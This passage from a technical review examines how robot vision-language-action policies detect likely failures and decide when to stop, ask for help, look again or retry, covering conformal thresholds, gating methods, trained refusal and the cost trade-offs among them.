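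The tests of FIPER covered three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped block) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). Many of the test attempts used objects of new sizes or in new positions. The table compares three kinds of threshold and gives the time of each alarm as a fraction of the maximum time allowed for an attempt.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Average time of alarm | False-alarm guarantee |
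|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 | Yes |
| Conformal constant | 59% | 87% | 0.45 | Yes |
| Separate limit at each time | 91% | 65% | 0.30 | No |

FIPER's main results, including a balanced accuracy of 78%, come from the threshold in the last row. Because it treats each moment separately, it reacts sooner and catches more failures, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The conformal band has the same balanced accuracy, with fewer false alarms but later warnings.

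Even with the two conformal thresholds, false alarms occurred in 16% and 13% of successes, although the permitted rate averaged 5.5% across the settings tested. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because many of the successes involved unfamiliar objects, which it doesn't cover. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful attempts to train one of the scores and to set its threshold, but a strict guarantee requires separate sets.

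### False alarms and missed failures

An alarm can go wrong by sounding during an attempt that would have succeeded, or by staying silent during one that fails. A guarantee can limit either rate:

$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{success})\le\alpha \qquad\qquad P(\text{no alarm}\mid\text{failure})\le\beta$$

FAIL-Detect and FIPER guarantee a limit only on false alarms. Römer and colleagues say so, and note that guaranteeing a limit on missed failures would require recorded failures, which they chose not to use. Both methods are calibrated on successful attempts, which show how high the score rises when all goes well, but not how high it rises when the arm is about to take the wrong cup.

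Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts, of which 900 succeed and 100 fail. With a 5% limit on false alarms, at most 45 of the successes will trigger one, on average. Even an alarm that never goes off would satisfy this guarantee, so the number of failures caught could be anywhere from none to all 100.

Limiting how often a robot misses steps where it needs help doesn't limit how often it asks unnecessarily. Karli and colleagues used conformal prediction to set their entropy threshold so that it would miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. In familiar arrangements it caught 82% of them, but only 32% of its requests came at such steps, so about two in three interrupted the robot unnecessarily. Even with an uninformative score, a robot can always meet a limit on missed steps by asking for help nearly all the time.

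| Method | Cases used for calibration | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | Scenes with a labelled correct plan | Tasks in which the correct plan is missing from the list |
| FAIL-Detect and FIPER | Successful attempts | Successful attempts that trigger an alarm |
| Entropy threshold of Karli and colleagues | Steps labelled as needing help | Such steps that trigger no request |

FIPER's requirement that both scores be high can also make it miss failures. Suppose a policy has collapsed onto the left cup, and a smear hides the fact that the right one is correct. The smear may raise the image score, but the sampled actions are all similar, so the action score stays low and no alarm sounds. Sounding the alarm when either score is high would catch this case. In Römer and colleagues' tests with the conformal band, that rule caught 98% of failures but also flagged 82% of successes.

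### What a new smear does to the guarantee

All these guarantees require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means shuffling them wouldn't change the probability of any result. The argument about ranks depends on this. If the 99 held-out images are clean and the hundredth image has a smear, the hundredth image's score is no longer equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and it may be the highest almost every time.

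Suppose the correct cup stays on the list in 90% of clean cases but only 50% of smeared ones. If a fifth of new images are smeared, the overall rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. If the lens stays smeared, the rate is 50% until someone wipes it. In both cases, the program would still use the threshold set for 90%.

An alarm calibrated on successful attempts can break its guarantee by flagging too many successes. Xu and colleagues found this on their real robot when they started with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula, or replaced the usual towel with a green one. With thresholds from ordinary conditions, most scores flagged most attempts as failures, and in some tests almost every success set off an alarm, although the intended limit was 5%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the successful attempts were slower and jerkier than usual, so perhaps some deserved a warning. In simulation,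 though, thresholds calibrated before the camera moved 10 cm still worked well afterward, so an alarm may still work even when a shift in the data removes its guarantee.

Too few alarms would be more dangerous. Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Such a score could stay low when the lens was smeared, as long as the arm moved normally. They didn't test blur, dirt or a frozen image.

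Adding smeared images to the calibration set would restore exchangeability if smears were as common there as in use. The guarantee would still hold only on average over all cases. If 10% of images have a smear, a robot could include the correct cup on its list for every clean image, omit it for every smeared one and still meet the 90% target. The guarantee therefore offers little protection to someone whose robot has a dirty lens.

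Xu and colleagues reduced the excess alarms by recording successful attempts in each new setting and giving each its own threshold. This works only if the robot can recognise which condition it is in and has enough successful attempts for each one. With *N* calibration attempts, the lowest false-alarm rate a conformal threshold can guarantee is 1/(*N* + 1), so a 5% limit requires at least 19 attempts. Xu and colleagues based the width of their band for the spill task on 12 to 18 attempts, and Römer and colleagues had ten successful attempts for each of their real tasks, both strictly too few for a 5% limit.

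Under a serious camera fault, even 19 successes are hard to collect. They would take about 700 attempts at the 2.7% success rate that Suh and colleagues measured with a frozen scene camera. A developer who calibrated on failures instead would get about 19 of them in 20 attempts. For severe faults, then, the limit on missed failures takes far fewer attempts to calibrate, and it is also the more important limit when the robot ought to stop.

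### Is the threshold or the score at fault?

Karli and colleagues object to conformal prediction for a different reason. Their conformal baselines reduce the uncertainty of all the tokens in a step to one number, such as entropy, and compare it with a threshold. They argue that this discards the pattern of uncertainty along the sequence, which their small transformer can use. In familiar arrangements, the transformer caught slightly fewer of the steps that needed help than the conformal threshold did, but 80% of its requests were justified, compared with 32% for the threshold.

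This is good evidence against the single entropy score but much weaker evidence against conformal prediction, which works with any score. An engineer could use the transformer's output as the score in the same procedure and choose the threshold that misses at most 20% of the steps that need help. That should keep the guarantee with far fewer unnecessary requests for help, though Karli and colleagues didn't try it. FAIL-Detect and FIPER already apply conformal thresholds to scores that track an attempt over time.

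Karli and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer applies when objects are moved or unseen. In those cases, the conformal threshold caught 75% of the steps that needed help, slightly below the guaranteed 80%. The transformer missed more than half of them, but 73% of its requests were justified, compared with 45% for the conformal threshold. Which method is preferable depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with an unnecessary question.

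Karli and colleagues then combined the familiar and unfamiliar attempts and drew both calibration and test cases from the mixture. The conformal threshold caught 80% again, and 43% of its requests for help were justified. Recalibration therefore restored the target rate, but it requires recorded and labelled examples of the new conditions, so it can't help the first time a robot encounters a smear.

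### Adjusting the threshold while the robot works

A robot that learns the outcome of each decision can correct its threshold as it goes, without assuming that new cases resemble old ones. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use a single number λ that makes the robot bolder when it is high and more cautious when it is low. After each decision the program updates it:

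$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\epsilon-\ell_t)$$

ε is the permitted average loss, η is now the size of the adjustment, and ℓ is the loss just observed, between 0 and 1. In the two-cup example, the loss is 1 when the robot takes the wrong cup and 0 when it takes the right one or asks. With ε = 0.10 and η = 0.05, each wrong cup lowers λ by 0.045 and every other outcome raises it by 0.005, so one mistake cancels the increases from nine decisions without a mistake.

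The average loss after *t* decisions satisfies

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\ell_s\;\le\;\epsilon+\frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta+K}{t}$$

where λ^safe is a setting cautious enough to bring the average loss within the limit over *K* decisions. Suppose the robot always asks when λ is 0.05 or lower, so *K* = 1, and starts at λ = 0.50. The bound is then 20% over the first 100 decisions and 11% over the first 1,000. It holds for any sequence of images, including one in which the lens becomes dirty halfway through.

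With the same numbers, if the lens is smeared from the start and every unaided reach goes to the wrong cup, the robot makes ten mistakes in a row before λ falls to 0.05 and it begins to ask for help. Each question then raises λ, so the robot soon reaches unaided again. In the long run, it takes the wrong cup in about one of every ten decisions while the smear remains, which the 10% limit allows. A larger η shortens the initial run of mistakes but doesn't lower this long-run error rate.

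Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and never on a policy that acts on camera images. In one test, a robot crossed a busy area among pedestrians whose movements came from a recorded video, and the method adjusted how strongly the robot avoided them. With a sufficiently large η, the robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. The target was an average distance of two metres from the nearest person, and the robot still came within about 1.1 to 1.3 metres at times. With the smallest η tested, the robot had a collision. A method that instead adjusted the size of its predicted regions for the pedestrians took 25 to 27 seconds and had collisions.

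In another test, a simulated robot picked items from a conveyor belt, and the program adjusted the belt's speed to keep failed grasps below 5%. It met the limit on average over 1,000 runs. But the relation between speed and failure never changed, so this test doesn't show how quickly the method would respond to a damaged camera.

The method also assumes that the robot finds out how each decision turned out. On the conveyor belt, it can count dropped items. With the two cups, the gripper closes on a cup either way, and the robot's sensors may not detect that it is the wrong one. A person would have to report each mistake, including those made when the robot hadn't asked for help. The assumption of a safe setting can also fail. Asking is safe while the arm is above the table, but if the arm is carrying a full cup when the lens becomes dirty, stopping to ask may not prevent a spill.

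## Should abstention be trained into the policy, added around it, or avoided?

Whether a robot should stop and ask depends on what mistakes and questions cost. Suppose that a correct grasp scores +1, a wrong one −4, and a question costs 0.5. If nobody is available to answer, acting beats stopping only above 80% confidence, as in the photograph task of Kang and colleagues. If a helper always gives the right answer, asking scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Acting with a probability *p* of success scores 5*p* − 4 on average, so it beats asking only when

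$$5p-4>0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>0.9$$

With a 70% chance of choosing the correct cup, reaching scores −0.5 and asking scores +0.5.

The 90% limit rises to 98% if asking a question subtracts only 0.1 from the score. If asking subtracts more than 1, the robot does better to stop without asking. If the helper is right 90% of the time, asking scores 0, the same as stopping.

Some researchers train the policy to refuse, look again or ask. Others leave the policy unchanged and add a gate, a separate program that allows or blocks its actions. There is also a case for letting the robot act and correct its mistakes quickly, because needless stops waste time and can make a task fail.

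### Training a policy to refuse

A policy trained to refuse can draw on everything it has learned about scenes and instructions, and it needs no second system. *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) joins a vision-language model to a diffusion policy and trains the pair to refuse. For each instruction, the vision-language model outputs an "act" or "reject" token. An "act" token carries a numerical description of the goal to the diffusion policy, while a "reject" token replaces that description with zeros, which stops the arm.

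Song and colleagues built the training examples from CALVIN, a simulated desk with a robot arm. They kept the recorded images but changed the instructions so that they no longer matched the scene. For example, "push the blue block" became "push the orange block" when there was no orange block. They made over 14,000 such instructions, including ones that involved missing objects, motions the arm can't perform and unsafe requests.

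In the main test, the robot received one impossible instruction and then a series of valid tasks in unfamiliar wording. The table shows how often it completed the first valid task, with and without the impossible instruction before it. Song and colleagues had trained the first two systems to stay still when an instruction was impossible.

| System | Without an impossible instruction | After an impossible instruction | Drop (points) |
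|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy alone | 65.2% | 43.7% | 21.5 |
| RoboFlamingo, a VLA | 62.0% | 46.0% | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o as a gate for the diffusion policy | 65.2% | 64.3% | 0.9 |
| RationalVLA | 80.9% | 74.3% | 6.6 |

RationalVLA completed the most tasks, but the impossible instruction reduced its performance more than it reduced the gated system's. Most of RationalVLA's lead comes from handling unfamiliar wording better, since it was already well ahead without the impossible instruction. The same holds on a real arm, where RationalVLA succeeded in 80% of two-part tasks that began with an impossible instruction and the gated system succeeded in 8.3%. Even when every instruction was valid, the gated system's policy completed only 16.7% of reworded tasks. These results are good evidence for training a policy to understand language, but they don't show that training it to refuse works better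 than adding a separate gate.

None of the refusals concerned a poor image. The "visual" defects in *RationalVLA* are instructions that name a colour or texture no object in the scene has. Other work on trained clarification also concentrates on language. Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA to detect false premises and offer a clarification or correction before acting, according to *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026). *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) starts a dialogue with the user when an instruction is ambiguous. Neither kind of training teaches the robot to stop when the user has clearly described the correct cup but the lens is smeared.

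Developers could extend Song and colleagues' method to images by adding smears to clean recordings. They would label the result "reject" if the smear hid the difference between the cups, and keep the recorded action if it covered only empty table. The policy would then have to learn to tell whether a smear hides something it needs. This would complement Guo and colleagues' training, which suits only damage that leaves the correct action clear.

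### Refusals that ignore the picture

Trained refusals can look reliable without depending on what the camera shows. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces AbstainEQA, a benchmark in which a model answers questions about a home from a robot's video. Half of its 3,272 questions can't be answered, for reasons such as a false premise or missing information. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 42.79% of these, while people abstained on 91.17%.

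The questions closest to the two-cup problem refer to one object when several fit the description, such as "the white cabinet" in a room with more than one. People abstained on 88.55% of these questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 4.4% and no model tested exceeded 10.6%. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, fine-tuned models learned which questions sound unanswerable, partly from words such as "who" and "design". Fine-tuning raised the abstention recall of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 26.94% to 83.27%. (Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.) Recall was the same when the researchers randomised the images. A version fine-tuned on the text alone reached 86.12%, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 85.07%.

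A refusal based only on the instruction's wording would be useless with a smeared lens, because the instruction is the same whether the lens is clean or dirty. Developers would have to pair the same instruction with some images that permit the action and others that don't. RationalVLA may have a similar weakness, because if no CALVIN scene contains an orange block, the word "orange" is enough to identify the instruction as impossible. Testing it with randomised images would show whether it has this weakness.

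Some data on unanswerable visual questions already exist. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that about 38% of the questions in VizWiz, a collection of questions blind people asked about images, have no reliable answer because of blur, occlusion or darkness. These examples contain no robot motions, but they could help train the part of a VLA that processes images.

Too much refusal is also a risk. When Wu and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain where evidence was missing, recall rose from 28.6% to 75.9%, but precision fell from 76.9% to 56.8%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. In another test, where an agent explored the home before answering, a more detailed prompt produced 99.5% recall and 49.9% precision. An agent that refused every question would score about the same, because half the questions had no answer.

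*VLN-NF* (2026) describes a similar problem in robot navigation. Some of its instructions name an object that isn't in the building, and the robot can find this out only by searching. Simply adding a "not found" action can make the robot give up too early. Likewise, a robot arm trained to refuse smeared images might stop when it could have resolved the doubt by moving its wrist camera.

### What released policies do now

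Hou and colleagues tested eight released VLAs, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on 1,413 simulated tasks with contradictory or impossible instructions. They compared each attempt with one in which the same policy started from the same position but received a valid instruction. π0.5 completed the original task in 94.5% of attempts with valid instructions and in 77.2% of attempts with contradictory or impossible ones.

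OpenVLA's success rate fell from 78.7% to 22.5%, but its motion suggests that it was still attempting the task rather than refusing it. The hand still made 76.5% of its usual approach towards the object on average, and its movements were only 27.6% smaller. Hou and colleagues call this pattern "failed persistence", meaning that the arm pursues the task but fails. A test of trained abstention therefore has to record whether the arm stopped, because a low completion rate could also come from clumsiness.

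Hou and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the policies to check the instruction and hold back if it conflicted with the scene. In both policies, the prompt reduced completion of valid tasks more than completion of invalid ones. For π0-FAST, completion fell by 38.8 percentage points on valid tasks and 20.8 on invalid tasks. For OpenVLA, it fell by 20.2 points on valid tasks and 5.4 on invalid tasks.

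These tests used clear images and examined policies on their own, so they wouldn't reveal whether other software in a company's robot lets it stop or ask a question. Speed checks like those Gupta tested can stop a fast motion, but they don't make the robot ask which cup is correct.

### Putting a gate around the policy

An engineer can add, test and replace a gate without retraining the policy, so a mistake in the gate doesn't damage the policy's skills. *Act, Think or Abstain* builds one from the VLA's own image and language features. It fits a mixture of three Gaussians to features from successful attempts and measures how far a new case *z* lies from the nearest one:

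$$S(z)=\min_k\sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)}$$

Here μ*ₖ* is the centre of a Gaussian and Σ*ₖ* describes its spread in each direction. A small classifier turns the distance into one of three decisions. If the decision is "think", the VLA's vision-language part describes the scene, the program adds the description to the instruction, and the gate scores the case once more. The robot then acts only if the new decision is "act".

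In simulation, 641 of the gate's 682 abstentions (94%) prevented a failure, as did 34 of 40 on a real arm. When the testers moved objects or changed the task, SmolVLA alone often ran for over 150 seconds before failing, and the gate cut the average time by 96%.

The evidence is weaker for camera faults. The tests changed objects, positions and instructions, but didn't include blurred or blocked images. The gate also decides before the arm first moves, so it can't respond if the lens gets dirty during the task.

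The lookup table built by He and colleagues checks every new image, and the robot switches to a safe fallback when the table flags one as unfamiliar. On seven unfamiliar scenes, with changes such as added objects, new shadows or animal pictures, a similarity threshold of 0.9 flagged all seven, while 0.75 flagged two. At 0.9, adding the arm's pose to the comparison reduced the flags to five, perhaps because a familiar pose made the whole input look more familiar. Including the pose could also make a smeared lens harder to detect, since the arm's pose stays normal.

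The results also show why a gate has to suit the policy it protects. The diffusion policy from He and colleagues chose the wrong demonstration in two of the seven scenes. The 0.75 threshold would have missed both and flagged two scenes in which the policy chose correctly. The 0.9 threshold would have caught both but also stopped the policy unnecessarily in the other five. The lower threshold suited the lookup table better, because the table found the right demonstration in all five scenes left unflagged at 0.75.

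Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a gate to predict the policy's errors instead of measuring how unfamiliar the image is. Their system, R2-VLA, supplies a VLA with recorded demonstrations that resemble the current scene. A small added network then estimates the distance *u* between the VLA's action chunk *â* and an expert's chunk *e*, defined by

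$$u^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(\hat a_i-e_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of values in the whole chunk, and σ*ᵢ* is the typical variation of that kind of value. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over for that decision. Liu and colleagues also trained the network with unsuitable demonstrations, so it would learn to ignore them when the VLA could still find the right action.

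The table shows the averages over four groups of LIBERO tasks, with π0-FAST as the VLA.

| When the robot asks | Success rate | Share of decisions handed to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| When the image is unlike the stored ones | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| When action entropy is high | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| When the predicted error is high | 72.0% | 49.0% |

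The learned signal beat random asking by 6.5 points at the same number of requests, so the timing of requests matters. It also beat entropy with fewer requests. But the robot still handed over nearly half of its decisions. At +1 for success and −4 for failure, a gain of 9.2 points over never asking is worth 0.46 per attempt. The total penalty for requests in an attempt would have to be smaller than that, so even one request with a penalty of 0.5 would be too many. The "expert" was another trained policy in simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure the burden such requests would place on a person. Liu and colleagues found that the robot asked less often as they added the expert's corrections to its stored demonstrations.

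Predicted error can also be high when no help is needed. If the instruction allows either cup, and the expert takes the right one while the policy takes the left, their actions differ greatly but both succeed. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) more directly targets the usefulness of help. A robot explores partly unknown terrain, and its policy learns when to ask from the robot's movement, its recent progress and the outcomes of earlier requests. For a robot arm, an equivalent method would learn that a person can identify the correct cup but can't help with a jammed gripper.

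### How many alarms a person would receive

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts, of which 10% would fail. A detector that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of successes would raise 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so 69% of the 260 calls to a person would be unnecessary.

The detector can still be worth having. The next table gives the total for the 1,000 attempts, assuming each call subtracts 0.5 from the score and always leads to success.

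| Failure rate and cost of a failure | Calls after alarms | Score if the robot never asks | Score if it asks after an alarm | Score if it always asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, cost 4 | 260 | 500 | 770 | 500 |
| 1%, cost 4 | 206 | 950 | 887 | 500 |
| 10%, cost 0.2 | 260 | 880 | 846 | 500 |

When failures are frequent and serious, the gate is worth using despite its false alarms, because attempts that trigger an alarm have a 31% chance of failing, compared with 10% for all attempts. Even if nobody can answer and each alarm ends the attempt with a score of 0, the total is 640, compared with 500 without the gate. If failures are rare or minor, the same detector does more harm than good, so a gate that helps a new robot could make results worse once the policy improves. The calculation also assumes that the helper answers the 260th call as carefully as the first.

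In *Act, Think or Abstain*, 94% of abstentions were justified, but that figure depends on how often the policies fail. The published success rates imply that the policies alone would have failed in about 56% of the simulated attempts. On ordinary LIBERO tasks with π0, the gate flagged 79.7% of failures and 12.4% of successes. At a failure rate of 10%, it would raise about 191 alarms per 1,000 attempts, and only 42% of them would be justified.

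### Acting first and correcting mistakes

Acting without asking makes most sense when a failed attempt is cheap and the robot can try again. Suppose that each failed grasp costs *c*, the robot notices the failure, and each new attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success. The average number of failures before the first success is (1 − *p*)/*p*, so the average score is

$$1-c\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

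With *p* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.2, acting is worth 0.91, compared with 0.5 for asking. Acting is better than asking whenever *p* exceeds about 29%. If a single mistake carries a penalty of 4 and ends the task, that threshold rises to 90%. A robot that stops at every doubtful image also loses time, and some policies get stuck once they pause.

Fast correction should work well for short camera faults. In the tests of Suh and colleagues, π0.5 received new images every quarter of a second. If the robot's hand moves at 20 cm a second, one bad image can misdirect it by up to 5 cm before a clean one arrives. A policy that executes 50 actions before using a new image, at 20 actions a second, would follow the bad image for 2.5 seconds, or 50 cm at the same speed. But even a quarter of a second is too long if the gripper opens in that time and drops an object on the floor.

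There is little direct evidence that policies recover from brief camera faults. When Chi and colleagues briefly blocked a camera, their policy carried on, but that was one demonstration on a task where small errors are easy to undo. Suh and colleagues left their camera faults in place from the start of each episode, so their low success rates don't show what happens after a brief fault. An experiment would have to vary how long the fault lasts and when it occurs, including the moment when the gripper closes.

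Retries also fail if the robot doesn't recognise its mistake or repeats it. When the salad dressing was missing in *LIBERO-PRO*, the arm grasped at the empty spot because the policy didn't check that the object was there. If a smear persists and a policy has learned only to reach for the left cup, retrying won't help.

Some mistakes prevent a retry. In an example from Song and colleagues, RoboFlamingo was asked for a missing orange block and put the red one in a cabinet instead. Its next task was to lift the red block from the table, which was no longer possible, but it kept trying until it ran out of time.

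### Looking again before asking

With the two smeared cups, a second look may be better than reaching, stopping or asking. Suppose that moving the wrist camera costs 0.1 and reveals the correct cup with probability *q*. If the view doesn't help, the robot asks. The average score is

$$q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot 0.5-0.1=0.4+0.5q$$

If *q* is above 20%, this is better than asking immediately. When the wrist camera has a clean lens, even a modest chance of a useful view justifies the movement.

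*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) proposes training policies to move a camera before grasping when they put the probability of success near one half, so that the robot can see the handle or hidden side of the object. To teach this, developers would move the wrist camera during recordings and include tasks that no single view can solve. The proposal has no results, but experiments by Mammadov and colleagues support the general idea. Their simulated students learned to turn and look when training rewarded them for succeeding with only their own limited observations.

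A gate could decide when to look again, but the robot still needs a policy or a programmed routine that moves the camera usefully. Similarly, asking a question helps only if the policy can act on the answer. Knowing which cup is correct doesn't help if every motion the policy proposes would fail, and in such cases the gate in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* can request retraining.

The robot also needs a suitable way to stop. An arm above an empty table can hold its position, but one holding a full cup has to keep the gripper closed and the cup level until someone responds. If no one does, it has to put the cup down using a camera it can't rely on. Developers would have to train or program a response for each stage of the task, whether the policy or a separate system triggers the stop.
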